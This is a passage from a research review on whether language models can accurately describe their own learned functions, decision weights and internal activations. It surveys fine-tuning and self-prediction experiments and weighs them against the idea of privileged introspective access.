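| Edit each position separately | A change to the network's copy of the input, mistaken for a change of operation |
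| Score reports separately for edits after the last layer | A report that changes only because the edit overwrote what its head reads |
| Change the encoded answer but not the operation | A report that works backwards from the answer |
| Count answers and reports together, problem by problem | Similar averages that come from different problems |
| Choose the edit on one set of problems and test it on another | A lucky result among many attempts |
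| Hold other directions at their normal values | An effect that travels by another route |
| Publish the result for every seed | An average that describes none of the networks |
| Train a matching network without a report | A state that exists only because of the report |
| Change only the prompt | A general sensitivity to anything unusual |
| Keep the output text fixed | A model that judges its state from its own words |
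| Give random feedback | A drift that would have happened anyway |
| Separate the injection from the length of the vector | A simple threshold rule |

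## What language models trained to explain themselves have shown

Researchers who train language models to describe themselves can rarely run so many controls. Most check the descriptions on items left out of training and compare the results with those of an untrained copy or a different model. The models describe things ranging from a function they have learned to compute to the kinds of text that activate an internal feature. Only some of these descriptions are evidence about whether a network represents its own operations.

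### Writing down a function learned from examples

A language model can sometimes state an operation without being trained to describe one. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 19 mathematical functions, with about 5,000 examples of each. Each example gave an input and its output, and identified the function only by a random string such as "rkadzu". The researchers then asked the model what each function computes. If an input of 19 gives 6, the right answer might be "x // 3", which divides by 3 and rounds down. The model could write definitions and work out inverses, but it failed on some functions.

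The random strings serve the same purpose as the arbitrary keys in the design with eight operations, because a function can't be guessed from its string. To measure how well guessing would do, the researchers put the wrong name in the question and checked how often the model still gave the target definition. A model that always writes one of the 19 definitions would do so 1 time in 19 on average, or 5.3 per cent. GPT-3.5 did better than this baseline.

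The researchers think it more likely that the model learned the function's definition during fine-tuning than that it remembered some examples and worked out the function when asked. A model without the fine-tuning, given up to 200 examples in its prompt and not allowed to reason in writing, did worse than the fine-tuned model did with no examples in its prompt.

A model that can define a function it has learned may not be describing its own operation. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances from "City 50337" to known cities, and the model could then say that the city was Paris. It had inferred a fact about the world from scattered evidence. The definition of "rkadzu" may likewise be an inferred fact, stored separately from whatever produces the function's outputs.

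One variant is harder to explain as the model storing a fact about a named object, because the functions have no names. The model trained on outputs from a random mixture of two functions, such as x − 1 and 3x, so an input of −9 sometimes led to −10 and sometimes to −27. The researchers asked the model to list the functions it could compute in this task, which is a question about its own behaviour, and it again did better than the baseline.

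In 2025, Betley and colleagues extended the method from functions to general tendencies. They fine-tuned models on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse choices, and the models described themselves as risk-seeking or risk-averse to match. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups this result with the one on functions, as cases where a model infers a common pattern from many training examples. On that view, a model learns about itself the same way it learns about City 50337.

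### Stating the weights behind a decision

"Risk-seeking" is a coarse description, and a model has a fair chance of getting it right by luck. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested much more detailed reports. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make: Macbeth always chooses between flats, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differ in five attributes, and each decision-maker has five random weights between −100 and +100. Given two options, the decision-maker picks the one with the higher total

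$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,o_i$$

where $w_i$ is the weight on attribute i and $o_i$ is the option's value on that attribute, on a common scale. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, 5,000 in all. The weights never appeared in the text.

The researchers had the models make 50 new choices for each decision-maker and used these to estimate the weights the models had actually learned. In separate conversations, they asked each model to imagine making such a choice and state how heavily it was weighing each attribute. The table gives the correlations between the estimated and stated weights.

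| What the researchers compared | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned weights, and the weights the model used | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reports by the original model, and the weights the fine-tuned model used | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports by the fine-tuned model, and the weights it used | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on correct reports for other decision-makers | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reports about decisions the researchers never taught, before report training | 0.46 | 0.40 |
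| Reports about decisions the researchers never taught, after report training | 0.71 | 0.70 |

A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29 per cent of the variation in the weights, and 0.74 means about 55 per cent. The original models scored close to zero, so common sense about what people want in a flat can't explain the result.

The report training used only 50 examples, one for each of 50 decision-makers, and the researchers tested the models on the other 50. The weights were random, so the examples contained no information about the weights in the test. The training must therefore have improved the models' ability to state something they had already learned.

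The last two rows of the table are weaker evidence. For these 100 new decision-makers, the models used the preferences they already had. Those preferences probably resemble most people's, so a different model might have guessed them too. The rows only compare reports before and after training, so they don't rule this out. Some of the improvement could also come from learning to use the scale, for instance by giving an unwelcome attribute a negative number.

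Singh and colleagues call this the most carefully controlled positive result on self-report, but they point out that fine-tuning may have given the models stored knowledge about their preferences. The models would then report correctly by recalling a fact, without monitoring their decisions. Plunkett and colleagues raise much the same possibility and take no position on whether the models introspect. For example, a model instructed to imagine being Macbeth could learn that Macbeth dislikes low ceilings just as it would learn this about a real person.

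A report can be accurate even if the model produces it by recalling a stored fact about its preferences. If the model also uses that fact when it chooses a flat, the report correctly describes a cause of the choice. If the choice comes from somewhere else in the network, the report and the choice agree only because both result from the same training. An experimenter can't distinguish these cases from behaviour alone, and would have to alter the stored fact and see whether the choices change along with the report.

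### Explaining features and interventions

Li and colleagues worked directly with a model's internals. They trained several models to describe features of Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on 1,550 features left out of training, 50 from each of 31 layers. Of their three types of question, the one about features is the furthest from asking about an operation, because the answer describes the kinds of input that activate a direction inside the model, such as "city names".

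They also tested the explainers on two kinds of vector not used in training. One was an ordinary activation, taken from the model as it processed text. The other was the difference between activations from two sentences, such as one about Paris and one about Rome. The automatic judge scored the held-out features, and the simulator scored these two kinds of vector.

| Explainer for Llama 3.1 8B | Held-out features | Ordinary activations | Differences |
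|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, the previous version | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with its conversion matrix fitted beforehand | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without training, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

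One baseline copies the description of the most similar training feature. The trained Llama beats it by about 18 points on held-out features, so it has learned more than how to look up similar examples. Training helps much less on ordinary activations. The trained Qwen comes within six points of the trained Llama on features like those in its training, but on ordinary activations it does less than half as well as a Llama model without this training.

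Training a model to explain itself also takes relatively little data. With 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8 per cent of those available, Llama reached 71 per cent of its final score from the judge. Qwen reached 35 per cent of its own final score, which was lower than Llama's. Llama's 71 per cent is about 54 points, slightly below the 58.5 that the copying baseline achieved with all the data but well above the 40.1 that Llama achieved without training. On ordinary activations, the same training set raised Llama's score only from 43.3 to about 44 points.

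The patching and ablation tasks come closer to describing operations, because the explainer has to predict how a change would affect the answer. Patching swaps an activation, and ablation removes a hint from the prompt. The ablation task had 12,642 training questions and 1,395 test questions. An exact match requires the explainer to say correctly whether the answer changes and what it is afterwards. Scores are percentages.

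| Question, and the model it concerns | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model | Explained by itself, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching, Qwen3 8B | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Patching, Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6 | 41.7 | 3.2 |
| Ablation, Qwen3 8B | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |
| Ablation, Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8 | 56.7 | 8.1 |

In every comparison, each model explained itself better than the other model explained it. The untrained Qwen rarely predicted that removing a hint would change the answer. It named the right answer 96.4 per cent of the time on ablation questions where removing the hint made no difference, but only 10.3 per cent of the time where removing it changed the answer.

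### An adapter with 4,097 numbers

Some of the improvement from training may come from giving a model the means to express what it could already decode. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, provide good evidence for this in at least one case. In this work, published by the company AE Studio, they left every weight of a language model as it was and trained only a small adapter, which changes an activation vector h before the model receives it as if it were a word:

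$$f(h) = \alpha h + b$$

Here α is a single number and b is a vector that does not depend on h. Vectors in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 entries, so there are 4,097 adjustable numbers.

The adapter lowered the error on held-out feature labels from 4.83 to 1.79. A full matrix with 16.8 million numbers did hardly better, at 1.74, and the researchers found that simpler adapters worked better on new kinds of data. They estimate that the vector b accounts for about 85 per cent of the improvement. b is the same for every activation, so it can't contain anything about the particular one the model is describing. When the researchers trained an adapter on labels written in capitals, they found that b carried mostly the format and style of the answer, while h supplied the meaning.

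Descriptions can have a lower error on labels because they match the labels' format, without being more informative, so a test on topics is more convincing. The researchers took vectors for 49,637 Wikipedia topics, trained an adapter on 44,673 of them, and had the model describe the other 4,964. They then used each description as a search query. The right topic was the top result for 1.3 per cent of the held-out topics without training and for 93.7 per cent with it, taking the best of six attempts at different strengths. An adapter this small cannot store the meanings of thousands of topics that were not in its training data, so the unchanged model must already have been able to turn these vectors into words.

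A further experiment tested whether the model could describe an unspoken intermediate step in its own computation, rather than a property of the input such as its topic. The researchers used 500 questions that involve such a step. For example, when asked in which country the poet who wrote *Twenty Love Poems and a Song of Despair* was born, the model answers "Chile" without mentioning Pablo Neruda. When the researchers had the model describe its activations at many layers and positions, the unstated name appeared at least once for 455 of the 500 questions, compared with 282 without training.

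Each question gives the name many chances to appear, and only 4.3 per cent of the individual descriptions contained it. Searching the same descriptions for an unrelated person's name would show how many matches arise by chance. The increase from 0.4 per cent without training suggests that most of the matches are real, unless the trained adapter produces more names of every kind.

"Pablo Neruda" is an intermediate result, between an input feature and an operation, like the marks in the program that counts x's. Only an intervention, such as the swap from "spider" to "ant", could show that the model used it. The researchers also warn that when the inserted vector has the wrong strength, the model can write a fluent description unrelated to that vector.

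Other researchers have trained models to answer open-ended questions about activations or changes in weights. Karvonen and colleagues (2025) train "activation oracles", which take an activation vector and a question about it, and answer in words. According to Li and colleagues, this scales up an earlier method for learning about a model's input from its activations. A user can ask an oracle about an operation, but a plausible answer is not evidence that the oracle has learned to describe operations unless someone has tested it on operations with known descriptions.

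Goel and colleagues (2025) train a LoRA adapter to describe how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. This approach is useful for studying whether a network can describe its own operations, because the right description depends on the model's weights and not just on the wording of the question it is asked. But fine-tuning can change what a model knows as well as what it does, so the description may concern either a new fact or a new operation.

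### Whether the self-advantage is privileged access

Li and colleagues conclude from their comparisons that models have privileged access to their own internals. This idea has quickly become prominent, and Barez and colleagues list it as one of four core hypotheses of mechanistic interpretability. Another is that networks represent concepts as directions.

Singh and colleagues accept that the advantage exists but say it follows from the architecture. A model necessarily works in its own representational space, which another model must first learn to translate. They see no more reason to infer a separate introspective process from this than from a native speaker's advantage over someone with a phrase book.

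Li and colleagues' data on feature descriptions largely support this explanation. Llama 3 8B's activations are 97 per cent similar to Llama 3.1 8B's on one measure, and Llama 3 explains Llama 3.1 just as well as Llama 3.1 explains itself. The much larger 70B model does far better once the researchers fit a matrix that aligns the two models' activations. Similarity is not the only factor, though. When the target was Gemma 2 9B, a version of Gemma trained to follow instructions scored 57.1, while Gemma itself scored 43.5 and Llama scored 34.5.

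The Gemma result contradicts the privileged access hypothesis as Li defines it, because another model explained the target better than the target explained itself. The Llama result also fails to show privileged access by Song and colleagues' stricter standard, because an outsider who has Llama 3 8B can describe the features equally well with the same amount of computation. Li and colleagues propose that similar activations lead to better explanations, so the two groups agree on much of the cause and differ mainly on whether it should be called "privileged access".

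A shared vector format explains less of a model's advantage in explaining itself on patching questions. On questions about Qwen, Qwen scored 5.8 points higher without the swapped activation than Llama did with it. On questions about Llama, Llama scored 45.2 per cent without the activation, while Qwen scored 41.7 per cent with it. At least half of the advantage in each case therefore does not depend on reading the inserted vector. Ablation questions contain only text, and Qwen's advantage is largest on them.

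An explainer's ability to simulate its target probably explains the ablation result. The correct answer depends only on what Qwen would say with the hint and what it would say without it. An explainer that started as a copy of Qwen can probably work out both by processing the problem much as Qwen does. Llama has to predict Qwen's mistakes, which differ from its own. Li and colleagues note that this experiment resembles one by Binder and colleagues (2024), who trained models to predict their own behaviour and found that they did so better than other models trained to predict it. Binder and colleagues acknowledged that the models might simply be simulating their own answers.

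Li's definition is meant to exclude such simulation, but the ablation experiment allows it. The explainers are given the outcomes for the training problems, but only the problem and the hint in the test. If Llama were also shown how Qwen answers the problem with the hint, the comparison would be fairer, and the 25-point gap would probably shrink.

The experiment with random decision weights does not establish this kind of privileged access either. The original GPT-4o can't report the weights even though it has almost the same representational space as the fine-tuned version, so sharing that space is not enough to report them. But the original model also never saw the choices. GPT-4o mini did see them and learned nearly the same weights as GPT-4o, so its reports would probably match GPT-4o's weights about as well as its own. In that case, neither model would have much of an advantage over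 the other in describing itself.

### Predicting one's own answers

Naphade and colleagues report a more positive result in Introspect-Bench, a set of tests from March 2026 that involves no special training in self-description. It contains 796 problems of four kinds:

- The model predicts which word will come at a given place, from first to tenth, in its own response.
- It predicts how it would resolve an ethical dilemma after reasoning in writing.
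- It sees one of its responses and identifies which of five similar questions produced it.
- It writes indirect clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model has to guess the word.

To test for privileged access, the researchers also had models make the same predictions about each other. On average, a model's predictions about itself were better than other models' predictions about it (p = 0.021). They conclude that leading models have privileged access to their own policies.

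The advantage seems modest and uneven. Self-prediction averages 64.2 per cent in the table, and the ten individual models average 63.4 per cent. If the individual rows show how well each model predicts the whole group, as seems likely, self-prediction was better for upcoming words and ethical dilemmas but worse for the other two tasks. Five of the ten models also have a higher average than self-prediction, so the advantage is only over the average model, which is a weaker result than an advantage over every other model. The other models also received no training data about the model they were predicting, as they would in the standard test.

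Two further experiments by Naphade and colleagues suggest explanations that don't involve self-monitoring. In one, they trained Qwen3 8B to begin its response to each of 500 questions with a randomly assigned word. The model could then say what its first word would be, although it had never been trained to do so. It had evidently learned to associate each question with a word, and could use that association both to respond and to answer questions about its response.

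The other experiment examined how Qwen3 32B predicts its choice in a dilemma. When asked for a prediction, the model spread its attention more widely over the text than when asked for an immediate decision. Copying the wider attention pattern into the immediate-decision run reproduced 23.9 per cent of the difference between the two answers. The researchers conjecture that the model analyses the dilemma more carefully when making a prediction. If so, the prediction comes from thinking about the dilemma itself, a first-order process, and matches the answer the model would reach by reasoning in writing.

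### Operations, inputs and stored facts

These studies differ most in how close the descriptions come to an operation.

| Study | What the model describes | Bearing on operations |
|---|---|---|
| Treutlein and colleagues | 19 functions it learned from examples | States the function, possibly as a stored fact |
| Plunkett and colleagues | Five weights for each of 100 decisions | States the settings of one kind of operation, possibly as stored facts |
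| Li and colleagues, features | The inputs that activate a direction | None directly |
| Li and colleagues, patching | The effect of changing an activation | Describes one consequence of an operation |
| Li and colleagues, ablation | The effect of removing a hint | Describes how the answer depends on the input |
| Pepper and colleagues | A topic or an intermediate result | Describes what an operation works on or produces |
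| Naphade and colleagues | Its own outputs, or what led to them | None directly |

The best evidence that language models can describe operations comes from the experiments on functions and decision weights. In both, the researchers chose the correct descriptions and kept them out of the training text, and the question alone did not reveal them. Treutlein and colleagues cover only 19 operations, but these are more varied than those of Plunkett and colleagues, who cover 500 weights. Every decision in the Plunkett experiments is the same weighted sum with different settings, much like the 841 operations of the form ax + by.

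Neither experiment tests whether the model can say how it carries out the operation. The experiments with features and patching examine the model's internals more closely, but their explainers describe inputs and outcomes. None of these studies checks a model's account of its own procedure against a known one. An experimenter could do this with the networks that Sun and Toneva trained to follow six different programs.

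Combining the two approaches could settle part of the dispute. An experimenter could fine-tune two copies of the same model to make decisions using different random weights, so that their representational spaces remain almost identical, and train each copy on the same number of reports about itself and about the other. The shared space would then help equally with both kinds of report. If each copy still described itself better, the experimenter could change its activations in the middle of a decision to reverse the weight on ceiling height, and ask for the weights in the same run. A report based on stored knowledge would give the old weight, while one based on the decision in progress would give the new one.
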